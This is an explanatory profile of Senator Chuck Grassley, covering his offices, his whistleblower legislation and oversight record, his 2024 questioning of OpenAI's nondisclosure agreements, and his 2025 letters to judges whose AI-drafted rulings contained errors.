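# Chuck Grassley: Iowa legislator, Senate Judiciary chair and whistleblower advocate

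## Who is Chuck Grassley, and what offices has he held?

Charles Ernest "Chuck" Grassley is a Republican who has represented Iowa in the United States Senate since January 1981. He has held elected office continuously since 1959. At 93, he is the oldest member of Congress and its longest-serving Republican ever. Until January 2027, he also chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, which oversees the Justice Department and reviews every nominee for a federal judgeship before the full Senate does.

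Grassley's speciality in Congress is whistleblowers, people who report wrongdoing or danger that they know of from working inside an organisation. People concerned with AI companies know of him because he began asking those companies in 2024 how they treat employees who raise safety concerns, and introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. The bill would bar employers from punishing such employees.

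### From Butler County to the Senate

Grassley first ran for office in 1956, seeking the Republican nomination for the Iowa House seat in Butler County, the farming county where he grew up. He lost to Wayne Ballhagen by 1,122 votes to 1,042, then ran again in 1958 and won. He took his seat in January 1959 at age 25, the youngest member of the chamber.

The Iowa legislature sits for only part of the year, and Grassley kept other jobs during his sixteen years there. He cut sheet metal at a factory, then worked on the assembly line of the Waterloo Register Company in the same city from 1961 until it closed in 1971. He had a master's degree in political science and taught at a local college for a year in the late 1960s. He also published a weekly newsletter about the legislature's work, "Grassley Reports".

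In 1974 Grassley ran for the US House to replace H. R. Gross, the retiring congressman for Iowa's 3rd district. The election came three months after Richard Nixon's resignation, in a bad year for Republicans, and Grassley won with about 51 per cent of the vote. After three terms in the House, he challenged Senator John Culver, a Democrat. Grassley won by 53.5 per cent to 45.5 in November 1980, on the day Ronald Reagan won the presidency.

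Iowans have re-elected Grassley to the Senate seven times, most recently in 2022 with 56 per cent of the vote, a comfortable margin but his lowest share since 1980. He has held a public meeting in each of the state's 99 counties every year he has been a senator, and presidential candidates who visit all 99 now call it doing "the full Grassley".

Grassley usually votes as a conservative. He voted to remove Bill Clinton from office in 1999 and voted against Barack Obama's health care law in 2009. He has also broken with his party on major issues. In January 1991, he was one of only two Republican senators to vote against war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. The Lugar Center, which scores members of Congress on how often they work with the other party, ranked him fifth among senators for 2015–2016.

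### What a chair can do

Most of the Senate's work happens in committees, and each committee has two leaders. The chair, who comes from the majority party, decides which hearings to hold and which bills and nominees come up for a vote, and directs most of the staff. The ranking member leads the minority party's side and has staff, questions witnesses and negotiates over bills, but cannot put anything on the agenda. When control of the Senate changes, the new majority party takes over every chairmanship. Grassley has been both a chair and a ranking member many times.

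| Post | When Grassley held it | What it lets the holder do |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, Special Committee on Aging | 1997–2001 | Hold hearings and investigate matters affecting older people; the committee cannot send bills to the Senate floor |
| Chair, Finance Committee | January–June 2001; 2003–2007; 2019–February 2021 | Steer bills on taxes, trade, Social Security and the public health insurance programmes |
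| Chair, Judiciary Committee | 2015–2019; since January 2025 | Schedule hearings and votes on federal judges; oversee the Justice Department and the courts |
| President pro tempore of the Senate | January 2019–January 2021; since January 2025 | Preside when the vice president is absent; stand third in line to the presidency |

The office of president pro tempore is mostly an honour. By custom the Senate gives it to the longest-serving member of the majority party, and the holder would become president only if the president, the vice president and the Speaker of the House could not serve.

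A committee chair's power is more practical. Much of it concerns oversight, Congress's work of investigating agencies and companies through letters, records requests, hearings and subpoenas. Any senator can send a letter, but the recipient can decline to answer it. A subpoena is a legal order to hand over records or testify. *Democrats Flip the Senate*, a briefing from the law firm Jenner & Block, explains that Senate chairs have less freedom to issue subpoenas than House chairs do. On Judiciary and Finance, the chair generally needs either the ranking member's agreement or a committee vote. The majority party has more seats on the committee, so a chair can usually win that vote if the party's members stay united. The ranking member doesn't have that majority, so recipients have more reason to answer a letter from a chair than the same letter from a minority senator.

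The chair of the Judiciary Committee has the power to decide how far to honour the "blue slip", a custom that no law requires. Before the committee takes up a nominee for a federal trial court, it asks the two senators from the nominee's state to return a blue form. If either withholds it, the nomination stops. In his first period as chair, Grassley stopped treating a missing slip as a veto over appeals court nominees but kept the veto for trial courts. President Trump wants to end the custom, and has called it "old and ridiculous" and attacked Grassley by name for keeping it, according to Raw Story's *GOP civil war looming as MAGA senator prepares to lead key committee* (2026). Grassley has repeatedly refused to give way.

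The custom still affected judicial nominations late in 2026. Trump nominated T. Elliot Gaiser, a Justice Department official, for a judgeship in Dallas, but John Cornyn, the outgoing Republican senator from Texas, withheld his slip. The White House then began sending Grassley's committee the paperwork for Steve Fahey, a former prosecutor whom Cornyn preferred. Grassley's office said he would consult colleagues on whether there was still time to confirm Fahey, according to a Reuters report relayed on VoteWiser's *Chuck Grassley* page.

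### The vocabulary of whistleblowing

Oversight depends a good deal on people inside the agencies and companies under investigation, because they know which records exist and what to ask for.

A protected disclosure is a report that the law forbids an employer to punish someone for making. Whether a report is protected depends on what it says and who receives it. For example, a statute may protect an engineer who reports a safety concern to a regulator, but not if the engineer takes it to a newspaper. It may also cover reports of broken laws but not of dangers that no law yet addresses.

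Retaliation is punishing a worker for making a report, through dismissal, demotion, threats or other harm. Laws against it mostly work after the event, by giving the worker a way to get the job back or recover money.

A nondisclosure agreement, or NDA, is a contract that forbids a worker to reveal an employer's information. Companies have ordinary reasons to want one, such as guarding trade secrets. But a broadly worded NDA can deter whistleblowing, since a worker who expects a lawsuit may keep quiet. A non-disparagement agreement goes further and forbids any criticism of the employer, often after the worker has left.

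### Taxes and health care with Max Baucus

For a decade, Grassley and Max Baucus, a Democrat from Montana, were their parties' leaders on the Senate Finance Committee, trading the roles of chair and ranking member as the majority changed. Grassley first became chair in January 2001, when the Senate was split 50–50, and that spring he and Baucus negotiated President George W. Bush's tax cut. Their version kept the four main elements of Bush's proposal but changed the details of each. It passed with the votes of twelve Democrats and cut taxes by about $1.35 trillion over ten years.

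Grassley lost the chair to Baucus on 6 June 2001, after Senator Jim Jeffords of Vermont left the Republican Party and gave Democrats the majority. Bush signed the bill the next day.

By 2009 Baucus was chair again and Grassley was ranking member, and the two spent months trying without success to find a health care bill that both parties could support. Obama recalls in his memoir that he asked Grassley whether any changes would win his vote, and that Grassley answered, "I guess not, Mr. President." Democrats came to see the talks as a delaying tactic. Grassley said he could not support a bill that required everyone to buy insurance, although he had earlier supported such a requirement. The committee approved the bill without his vote.

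### Three Supreme Court nominations

As Judiciary chair in 2016, Grassley blocked a Supreme Court nomination by refusing to hold a hearing. Justice Antonin Scalia died that February, and before Obama had named a replacement, Grassley and the committee's other Republicans announced that they would hold no hearing for anyone Obama chose. Grassley argued that, with the presidential election less than nine months away, the American people "shouldn't be denied a voice" in the choice. Obama nominated Merrick Garland, an appeals court judge, in March. The nomination lapsed without a vote in January 2017, and Trump filled the seat.

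Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg died in September 2020, less than seven weeks before the presidential election, and Trump nominated Amy Coney Barrett to replace her. This time Grassley supported a prompt vote, and the Senate confirmed Barrett eight days before the election.

Democrats accused him and his colleagues of inventing a principle in 2016 and dropping it once it became inconvenient. Grassley replied that the decision in 2020 belonged to the new Judiciary chair, Lindsey Graham, and the Senate majority leader, and that he had always said so. He also argued that voters' wishes for the court were unclear in 2016 because they had given the White House and the Senate to different parties, whereas one party held both in 2020.

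The first reply is accurate, but it leaves out that Grassley said in 2018, and again in the summer of 2020, that he would hold no hearing on an election-year vacancy if he were still chair, because of what he had promised in 2016. So he had a view of what the rule required, and then backed colleagues who did the opposite. Divided government does separate the two cases, but that distinction fits poorly with a slogan about giving the people a voice, which would seem to apply at least as strongly when the election is weeks away.

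Trump nominated Brett Kavanaugh in July 2018, between those two episodes. Grassley called him "one of the most qualified Supreme Court nominees" ever to come before the Senate and set hearings for early September. Democrats objected that the committee had not obtained many of the records from Kavanaugh's years in the Bush White House. Then Christine Blasey Ford, a psychology professor, said publicly that Kavanaugh had sexually assaulted her when both were teenagers, which he denied.

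Grassley reopened the hearing for a day and brought in Rachel Mitchell, a sex-crimes prosecutor from Arizona, to question Ford for the committee's Republicans, all of whom were men. The committee approved Kavanaugh 11 to 10 the next day. One Republican, Jeff Flake, insisted on further FBI interviews, which took up to a week, and the full Senate then confirmed Kavanaugh 50 to 48. Democrats called the FBI inquiry too narrow to settle anything. Grassley later published a 414-page report in which his staff said they had found no evidence to support the accusations.

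### What changes on 3 January 2027

Democrats won the Senate in the November 2026 elections. A week after the vote, K&L Gates' *Congressional Oversight Following the Midterm Elections* (2026) put their majority at 54 seats or more, and Reuters later reported 56. When the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027, Grassley will lose the Judiciary chair and the office of president pro tempore. Jenner & Block report that Democrat Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island plans to lead the committee. Grassley will regain the courtesy title of president pro tempore emeritus, which he held from 2021 to 2025.

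Senate Republicans' term limits are expected to keep Grassley from becoming Judiciary's ranking member, regardless of the election result. A member may serve at most six years as chair of a committee and six as its ranking member. The law firm Akin Gump's *Shaping the 119th Congress* (November 2024) listed Grassley as having used up his time as Judiciary ranking member, with two years left as chair. Those two years end in January. Mike Lee of Utah is next in line to be the committee's top Republican.

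The Budget Committee is the likelier place for him. *Committee Musical Chairs* (2026), a July forecast that assumed Republicans would keep the Senate, predicted that Grassley would become Budget chair. With Democrats in control, the equivalent post would be ranking member. He held that post in 2023 and 2024, so he has time left under the six-year limit. His return to it is an inference from seniority and party rules. Republicans may decide otherwise, since they can pass over a senior member or waive a term limit, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin chairs the committee now. K&L Gates expected members to settle such questions informally in the ten weeks before the new Congress.

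Whatever the party decides, Grassley keeps his vote, his staff, and the right to introduce bills and send letters. He loses the power to call a Judiciary Committee hearing or start the process of issuing a committee subpoena.

Grassley's term runs until January 2029, when he will be 95. Some Republicans would like him to leave sooner because Rob Sand, a Democrat, won the Iowa governorship in November and would choose a replacement if the seat fell vacant. Grassley raised this concern at a party event in September, saying "I don't plan on dying in office" but that if he did, he would not want a Democratic governor picking his successor. Sand has said he would be interested in appointing an independent.

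The day after the election, a spokesperson said that Grassley would serve out his term (Sivak, 2026, *Grassley won't retire early after Democrat wins Iowa governorship*). He has not said whether he will run again in 2028 (Vaillancourt, 2026, *Republican Senator, 93, Shuts Down Calls on Him to Resign ASAP*).

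## How did he become known as an advocate for whistleblowers?

Grassley became interested in whistleblowers through a dispute over the defence budget. As a new senator in the early 1980s, he wanted to freeze all federal spending, including the Pentagon's, while President Ronald Reagan, a fellow Republican, was expanding the military. Grassley needed to know whether a freeze would harm national security, and Pentagon employees were best placed to tell him.

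### Spinney, Fitzgerald and the attorney general

Franklin "Chuck" Spinney was a Pentagon analyst who compared the department's five-year spending plans with the likely cost of the weapons in them. Grassley phoned the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, to ask for a meeting with Spinney. The Pentagon agreed to send Spinney over but didn't. Grassley then drove to the Pentagon in his orange Chevette, but officials still would not let him see Spinney, as he recalled in *Prepared Remarks by Senator Chuck Grassley of Iowa* (2019).

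Spinney testified about six weeks later, in February 1983, at a joint hearing of the Senate's Budget and Armed Services committees. Using Weinberger's own figures, he calculated that the plan for 1983–87 would cost $500 billion more than promised. Grassley later told the Senate that defence officials had tried to block the hearing, according to the Congressional Record's *Disconnect Between the Future Years Defense Program and the President's Budget* (1995). The Pentagon protested that Spinney had ignored the savings from Reagan's cost controls, as TIME's *It's the Pentagon vs. Congress* reported. Grassley and allies in both parties won a freeze on defence spending in 1985. He credits the evidence from inside the Pentagon, though alarm about the federal deficit also increased support for it.

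Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force cost expert, had already lost his job once for testifying to Congress in November 1968 that the C-5 transport plane was running $2 billion over budget. The Air Force dismissed him in 1970, and he returned to his old post only in 1982, under a court order.

In June 1984, Grassley called Fitzgerald before his Judiciary subcommittee. The Air Force said Fitzgerald could appear only as a private citizen, so Grassley addressed an empty chair and accused the service of "bureaucratic shennanigans". He also said the "vast majority" of spending on major weapons was waste. Even many of the Pentagon's critics would have called that an overstatement, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Senators chafe as Air Force restricts whistleblower again*. But the same article described an internal memo in which another Pentagon analyst, Thomas Amlie, explained how the waste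 arose. The Pentagon paid contractors whatever they said they had spent, plus a profit. It priced aircraft and missiles the same way as spare parts, so the absurd prices of the parts were no accident.

Grassley drove to the Pentagon again, this time with a subpoena, and handed it to Fitzgerald in front of about 50 reporters. Fitzgerald then told the subcommittee that bad management had "shot down more airplanes, sunk more ships and immobilized more soldiers" than all the country's enemies, according to TIME's *Washington*.

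Grassley's dispute with the Justice Department that autumn had a less clear outcome. Three shipbuilders had asked the Navy for about $1.8 billion in extra payments between 1968 and 1976, and Navy officials alleged that parts of the claims were false. *Information On Three Investigations By The Department Of Justice Into Navy Shipbuilding* (1985), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, states that the department investigated all three companies and prosecuted none, citing insufficient evidence and the companies' legal defences. The department reopened one of the cases in July 1984 after new allegations.

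On 1 October, Grassley's subcommittee served a subpoena for the Justice Department's files. Attorney General William French Smith did not hand them over, and a month later Grassley began proceedings to hold him in contempt of Congress, as The Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief* (1984) reported. Grassley was a first-term Republican acting against an attorney general of his own party, less than a week before Reagan stood for re-election. A department official called the citation "out of place" because Grassley had signed it outside a session of the subcommittee. The full Senate never voted on it.

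### The False Claims Act

The shipbuilding cases raised the question of what anyone could do about fraud that the Justice Department chose not to pursue. The False Claims Act of 1863, passed to catch crooked suppliers to the Union army, allowed a private person to sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered, in what lawyers call a qui tam suit. In 1943 Congress cut the rewards and barred suits based on anything the government already knew, and few people sued after that. In 1984 a federal appeals court threw out a suit by the state of Wisconsin because the state had already reported the fraud to federal officials, which it was legally required to do.

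Grassley and Howard Berman, a Democratic congressman from California, wrote the amendments that revived the law in 1986. A suit now works like this:

1. Someone who knows of fraud against the government files a complaint in federal court. This is usually an employee of the company, but need not be. The complaint stays secret for at least 60 days, even from the company, while the Justice Department investigates.
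2. The department decides whether to join. If it does, it takes over the main work of the case. If it declines, the whistleblower may carry on alone.
3. A company that loses owes three times what the fraud cost the government, plus a penalty for each false claim. Before 1986 it owed double.
4. The whistleblower receives 15 to 25 per cent of the recovery if the government joined, and 25 to 30 per cent if it did not. The old law had set maximum shares but no minimum, so a whistleblower could win and get almost nothing.

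If a hospital chain cheats Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, out of $10 million, tripling the loss gives $30 million before penalties.

| | Government joins | Government declines |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower's share | 15–25% | 25–30% |
| Whistleblower receives | $4.5–7.5 million | $7.5–9 million |
| Government keeps | $22.5–25.5 million | $21–22.5 million |

With triple damages, the government keeps twice what it lost even after paying the largest reward. Most companies settle for less than triple damages, which reduces both the reward and the government's share. Whistleblowers who proceed without the government's help get a larger percentage because they take a larger risk. They have to find lawyers willing to work for years on a case that may pay nothing.

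The 1986 amendments also barred retaliation. An employee fired for trying to stop fraud against the government can sue to get the job back and receive double the lost pay.

Settlements and judgments under the Act exceeded $6.8 billion in the year to September 2025, the highest annual total on record, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. More than $5.3 billion of that came from whistleblowers' suits. Whistleblowers also filed 1,297 new suits that year, beating the previous record of 980. The total since 1986 is more than $85 billion, and the department credits Grassley's leadership for the amendments. These totals count what companies agreed or were ordered to pay, which may differ from what the government collected. Grassley also says the law deters hundreds of billions of dollars in fraud, but that figure can't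 be checked in the same way. The targets have changed since the days of Fitzgerald and the spare parts, and health care now accounts for over $5.7 billion of the annual total.

The government can also have a whistleblower's suit dismissed. Brook Jackson worked for Ventavia, a company that ran test sites for Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trials, and sued over the trials' scientific integrity. The Justice Department first declined to join the case and later asked the court to dismiss it, arguing that it lacked merit and conflicted with public health policy. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in November. The Act lets private citizens sue, but Judge Don Willett wrote in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group* (2026) that the claims "remain the Government's to control". The court also rejected Jackson's retaliation claim.

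That control matters because opponents argue that the law hands the president's power to private people. Clarissa Zafirov, a Florida doctor, sued her employer in 2019, alleging that it gave Medicare false diagnosis codes to get higher payments. The defendants replied that anyone who sues in the government's name acts as a federal officer, whom the Constitution requires the president to appoint. A federal judge in Florida agreed in 2024 and dismissed the case.

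The Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court for Florida and two neighbouring states, reversed that ruling on 1 September 2026. A federal officer must exercise significant authority and hold a continuing position, and the court ruled only on the second requirement. A whistleblower's role lasts for one case, pays only if the case succeeds and cannot pass to a successor, according to the opinion on LAW.co's *Clarissa Zafirov v. Florida Medical Associates, LLC* (2026) page. The judges sent back to the lower court the defendants' other arguments, that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone and that the president cannot supervise private suits closely enough to ensure the laws are faithfully executed.

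The defendants had until 16 October to ask the appeals court to rehear the case and until 30 November to petition the Supreme Court, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Neither filing had been publicly reported by early December. Every appeals court to decide the question has upheld the law, but three Supreme Court justices have shown interest in the question, and Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026) predicts that it will eventually reach the Court. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania and New Jersey, is considering the same challenge in an appeal against a $1.64 billion judgment, the largest ever under the Act.

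### Government workers, tax informants and gag orders

The False Claims Act deals with money, but Grassley also sought to protect whistleblowers' jobs, the issue in Fitzgerald's case. He worked with Carl Levin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, on a bill to protect federal employees who report wrongdoing. Reagan vetoed one version in 1988, and George H. W. Bush signed another the next year.

The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers reports of lawbreaking, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, and "substantial and specific" dangers to public health or safety. It therefore protects federal employees who report a danger even when no law has been broken. The Act also changed the burden of proof. An employee now only has to show that the report was a contributing factor in the punishment, and the agency must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have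 done the same without the report. The Act left out the FBI and the intelligence agencies, which have separate and weaker rules.

In 2006, as chair of the Finance Committee, Grassley extended guaranteed rewards to people who report tax cheating. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had long paid informants at its discretion. His provision entitled them to 15 to 30 per cent of what the IRS collected in large cases, generally those with more than $2 million in dispute. Unlike whistleblowers under the False Claims Act, who can sue contractors themselves, tax informants have to wait for the IRS to act. The best-known payment, $104 million in 2012, went to Bradley Birkenfeld, a former UBS banker who had exposed how the Swiss bank helped Americans hide money and had gone to prison for his own part in the scheme. Congress did not protect tax informants from being dismissed by their employers until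 2019.

In the 1980s the Reagan administration told employees with security clearances to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA) covering even "classifiable" information, a term that could include papers nobody had marked secret. Fitzgerald refused to sign. Starting in 1988, Grassley got Congress to use its annual spending bills to bar agencies from spending money to enforce an NDA unless it stated that employees kept their legal right to report wrongdoing.

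The Whistleblower Protection Enhancement Act of 2012, which Grassley co-sponsored, made this "anti-gag" rule permanent. It also restored protections that courts had removed, such as those for employees who reported a problem to the supervisor responsible for it. Under the rule, people signing an NDA are informed that it doesn't override their right to go to an inspector general or Congress, though the NDA remains in force and classified information stays secret. In October 2017 Grassley objected to an agreement that was keeping an FBI informant from talking to Congress about a Russian uranium company, and the Justice Department released the informant from it within days.

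None of this helps most people who work for private companies. Congress has protected them one industry or one kind of offence at a time, so no general federal law covers them, and state laws vary. A 2002 law, whose whistleblower provisions Grassley wrote with the Democrat Patrick Leahy, covers employees of publicly traded companies who report fraud on shareholders. Other statutes cover nuclear plants, airlines and carmakers. An engineer at a privately owned software company who warns of a danger that no law addresses may have no federal protection, and the anti-gag rule does not apply to the company's NDAs. Grassley encountered this gap when he questioned OpenAI in 2024.

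### David Graham and Vioxx

Grassley's investigation of the painkiller Vioxx shows how an insider can help an inquiry. Its maker, Merck, withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after the company's own clinical trial found that patients who took it for more than 18 months had about twice the risk of a heart attack or stroke. By then the drug had been on sale for five years, and some 20 million Americans had taken it.

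David Graham, a safety scientist at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had reached a similar conclusion that summer. He and his colleagues had studied the records of about 1.4 million patients of Kaiser Permanente, a health insurer in California. They compared people on Vioxx with people on Celebrex, a rival drug. Serious heart disease was about one and a half times as common on Vioxx, and more than three times as common at high doses. Graham wanted to say publicly that doctors should stop prescribing the high dose. His managers pressed him to soften the conclusion. One argued that Graham shouldn't recommend a warning about high doses because the FDA wasn't planning one.

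Grassley, then chair of the Finance Committee, had his staff interview Graham and collect FDA e-mails, and he called Graham to testify before the committee on 18 November. Graham said Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 139,000 extra heart attacks and sudden cardiac deaths. He said the FDA was "virtually defenseless" against another such drug and named five medicines already on sale that worried him. Two of them, Bextra and Meridia, later left the American market over safety concerns.

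FDA officials said the disagreement was ordinary scientific review and disputed Graham's estimate, which applied the risk found in clinical trials to prescriptions nationwide. His total is therefore uncertain, though *The Lancet* published the study, with almost the same estimate, a few months later. Merck had already taken Vioxx off the market, but the hearing brought out how the FDA had treated one of its own scientists who found the danger. Graham blamed the agency's structure, in which the officials who had approved a drug also had the main say over whether it was dangerous.

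Graham kept his job. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to order new safety studies and label changes after approving a drug. Grassley had wanted to go further and make the drug safety office independent of the officials who approve drugs, but the Senate narrowly rejected his plan.

### Does it matter whom the whistleblower embarrasses?

Democrats have accused Grassley of championing whistleblowers when their evidence hurts Democrats and neglecting them when it hurts President Trump. His earlier record doesn't fit that charge well, since Spinney, Fitzgerald and Graham all embarrassed Republican administrations. The Senate's Whistleblower Protection Caucus, which he founded with the Democrat Ron Wyden, has had equal numbers of members from each party, as Grassley noted in a speech published by the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group. The evidence since Trump took office is more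 mixed.

In 2019 an intelligence officer reported that Trump had pressed Ukraine's president to investigate Joe Biden. Trump attacked the officer, whose name was not public, and demanded to meet his accuser. Grassley said on 1 October that the whistleblower "ought to be heard out and protected" and that others should respect the request for confidentiality. He could support protecting the officer without agreeing with the report, and he voted to acquit Trump at the impeachment trial that followed.

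In April 2020, Trump dismissed Michael Atkinson, the intelligence agencies' inspector general, who had handled the complaint. Grassley held up two of Trump's nominees that June until the White House explained this and another dismissal. His response was milder when Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. He said there might be good reasons, and joined the committee's senior Democrat in a letter pointing out that Trump had not given Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. Grassley did block nominees that summer, but over tax credits for wind and solar power.

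Grassley's release of an FBI record in July 2023 did more damage to his reputation for care. The record contained an informant's claim that the head of a Ukrainian energy company had talked of paying $5 million each to Joe Biden and his son Hunter. People inside the Justice Department had told Grassley about the record. The FBI warned that the claim was unverified and that publishing it could endanger a source. In February 2024, prosecutors charged the informant, Alexander Smirnov, with inventing the story. He pleaded guilty that December, and a judge sentenced him to six years in prison.

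Grassley replied that he had been asking whether the FBI properly investigated the claim, and that the bureau had treated Smirnov as credible for years. Those are fair points about the FBI. But his office had announced the release as a record of an alleged Biden "bribery scheme", and most people would have remembered the bribe rather than the question about the FBI's investigation. Smirnov was also a paid informant, not a whistleblower. The officials who told Grassley that the record existed could have been acting properly even though its contents were false.

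Democrats most often cite the case of Erez Reuveni, a Justice Department lawyer. The department dismissed him in April 2025 after he admitted in court that it had deported a man to El Salvador by mistake. In June, Reuveni sent Congress a written disclosure about Emil Bove, a senior department official whom Trump had nominated to an appeals court. He said Bove had told colleagues they might have to ignore court orders against deportations, and had used an obscenity about the courts. Bove denied advising anyone to defy an order. Reuveni later supplied e-mails and text messages in which colleagues appeared to refer to the remark.

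Democrats on the Judiciary Committee asked Grassley to let Reuveni testify before they voted on Bove. He refused and called the vote on 17 July, and the Democrats walked out. The Senate confirmed Bove by 50 votes to 49. Grassley said his staff had examined the documents and found government lawyers arguing aggressively over what court orders meant, which he did not consider misconduct. He also complained that Democrats had timed the release of the allegations to damage the nomination. The messages leave room for argument about what Bove intended, which was a reason to question him and Reuveni under oath. Grassley had done that with Graham and might have done it here with a day's delay.

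Grassley gave much more attention to other insiders that year. In 2022 the FBI had opened an investigation, named "Arctic Frost", into attempts to overturn Trump's defeat in the 2020 election. It became part of special counsel Jack Smith's criminal case against Trump. In October 2025 Grassley used records from whistleblowers to reveal that investigators had obtained phone data for eight Republican senators and a congressman, covering several days around the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. The data showed whom they had called and when, but not what they said. Later that month he published 197 subpoenas seeking information about more than 400 Republican people and organisations. He called the affair "arguably worse than Watergate".

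Smith says the phone records were a lawful and ordinary way to find out whom Trump and his allies had contacted, and that he would have sought Democrats' records if they had called Democrats. Critics say the disclosures helped an administration already determined to punish the people who had investigated Trump. The FBI dismissed agents who had worked on the case soon after Grassley's first release. Grassley says the public has a right to see how widely the investigation reached and that he pursues misconduct under presidents of both parties. Secret demands for senators' phone records are a proper subject for oversight, whatever the senators' party. But Grassley published Arctic Frost records for months and never gave a hearing to Reuveni, who had made his allegations under his own name and offered to testify.

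## How did he come to question AI companies?

Grassley's interest in AI companies began with employment contracts. In the spring of 2024, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, faced criticism over agreements that barred departing employees from criticising the company and let it cancel their vested equity, the stake they had already earned. OpenAI dropped those terms in May, but some insiders thought its contracts still kept people from talking to the government. They took their complaint to Grassley that summer.

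### OpenAI's agreements

On 4 June 2024, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees and two came from Google DeepMind. Six of the thirteen, including four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws would not help them, because many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal.

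The signatories asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against people who raised concerns about risk, and to set up an anonymous way of taking such concerns to the board, regulators and an independent body. They also wanted companies to tolerate open criticism, and not to retaliate against anyone who published confidential information after other routes had failed. Grassley later described this as a demand that companies exempt employees from their NDAs, but the signatories had asked for less than that. They accepted that companies could protect trade secrets, and that employees should try the anonymous route first once a company had set one up.

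The same month, one or more anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers filed a formal complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices the financial markets. Their lawyer, Stephen Kohn, then sent a seven-page letter to the SEC's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July. The SEC does not regulate AI safety, but it enforces the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which bars companies, including privately owned ones, from obstructing people who want to report securities violations to the agency. It also pays rewards for useful reports.

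*Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), published by Kohn's law firm, KKC, summarises the allegations. OpenAI's non-disparagement clauses allegedly made no exception for reports to the SEC. Employees allegedly had to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, keep the agreements themselves secret, and give up any reward for whistleblowing. The consent requirement was the most serious for investigators, because OpenAI would learn of a report before the government did and could forbid it.

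Grassley's office gave the letter to The Washington Post (2024), which published the story on 13 July. Grassley told the paper in a statement that "OpenAI's nondisclosure agreements must change". He had therefore reached a conclusion before 19 July, when his staff first spoke to the company about its records. They spoke again on 29 July, and on 1 August he wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

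In the letter, Grassley (2024) made three requests, with answers due by 15 August:

1. Had OpenAI removed the restrictive provisions from its employment, severance, non-disparagement and nondisclosure agreements? If so, he wanted copies of the new versions.
2. How many times since the start of 2023 had employees asked OpenAI for permission to disclose information to federal authorities? He wanted the records of each request, including whether the company had agreed.
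3. How many SEC investigations had OpenAI faced in that period, on what grounds, and with what result?

The second request was the most directly relevant to the whistleblowers' allegations. Any entry on the list would show that an employee had felt the need to ask permission. An empty list would prove less, since employees who feared the company's answer might never have asked.

Grassley wrote as ranking member of the Budget Committee, without a chair's powers. He cited his complaints from 2014 and 2017 about NDAs in federal agencies, when he was trying to get officials to follow the anti-gag rule. He objected to OpenAI's contracts for the same reason, that no contract should prevent someone from reporting wrongdoing to the government.

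He also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had squeezed safety testing of its GPT-4o model into a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Although Grassley said he was examining the company's safety protocols and NDAs, none of his three requests concerned the tests.

OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois replied that the company had voided the non-disparagement terms for current and former employees in May and had since updated its documents. She said its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency. Altman added on X that OpenAI had given up the power to cancel vested equity, which he said it had never used. These replies addressed the ban on criticism but did not settle whether employees' contracts had required consent to speak to the authorities or made them give up whistleblower rewards, because a company policy could not show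 what the contracts contained.

When Grassley's letter became public, OpenAI had not given his staff the records they requested in July, his spokesperson said in a Washington Post article carried by the Press Herald. The company had replied the day before to a different group of senators, led by the Democrat Brian Schatz. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever gave Grassley the records. A 2025 release from his office mentions the letter to Altman but no reply. It is also unclear whether the SEC took any action against OpenAI. Kohn said in July 2024 that the agency had responded to the complaint, but the Post could not determine whether it had opened an investigation.

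LawAI, a legal research group, traces the AI Whistleblower Protection Act partly to the controversy over OpenAI's exit papers, which persuaded lawmakers and people in the industry that existing law left gaps.

### Judges who relied on chatbots

As Judiciary chair from January 2025, Grassley could expect more cooperation, and two federal judges gave it to him within about two weeks.

Henry Wingate, a judge in Mississippi, issued an order on 20 July 2025 that temporarily blocked a state ban on diversity programmes in public schools. The order misquoted the law, named parties who were not in the case and referred to four people who did not appear in it. Wingate replaced it with a corrected version that kept the original date and called the errors "clerical". On 23 July, Julien Neals, a judge in New Jersey, withdrew a decision in a lawsuit over a drug company's shares. The decision contained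 invented quotations and stated that other courts had let cases go ahead when they had dismissed them.

Grassley wrote to both judges on 6 October. He asked whether they or their staff had used generative AI and whether anyone had entered confidential case information into it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Scrutinizes Federal Judges' Apparent AI Use in Drafting Error-Ridden Rulings*. He also asked them to restore the original orders to the public record.

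In his reply, Wingate (2025) said a law clerk had drafted the order with Perplexity, an AI search tool, using only public information, and that the court had posted an early draft by mistake. He declined to restore that draft in case someone cited it, though a copy remained in the file as an exhibit to a motion. Reuters' *2 federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reported that Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT without permission. Wingate now has a second clerk check every draft and attach a printout of each case it cites. Neals has forbidden his clerks and interns to use AI in drafting.

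The courts had begun addressing the wider problem before Grassley wrote. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told him that it had set up a task force earlier that year and sent interim guidance to all federal courts on 31 July. The guidance advised staff to verify everything an AI tool produced and warned against letting AI decide cases. It also left judges to consider whether to disclose their use of AI.

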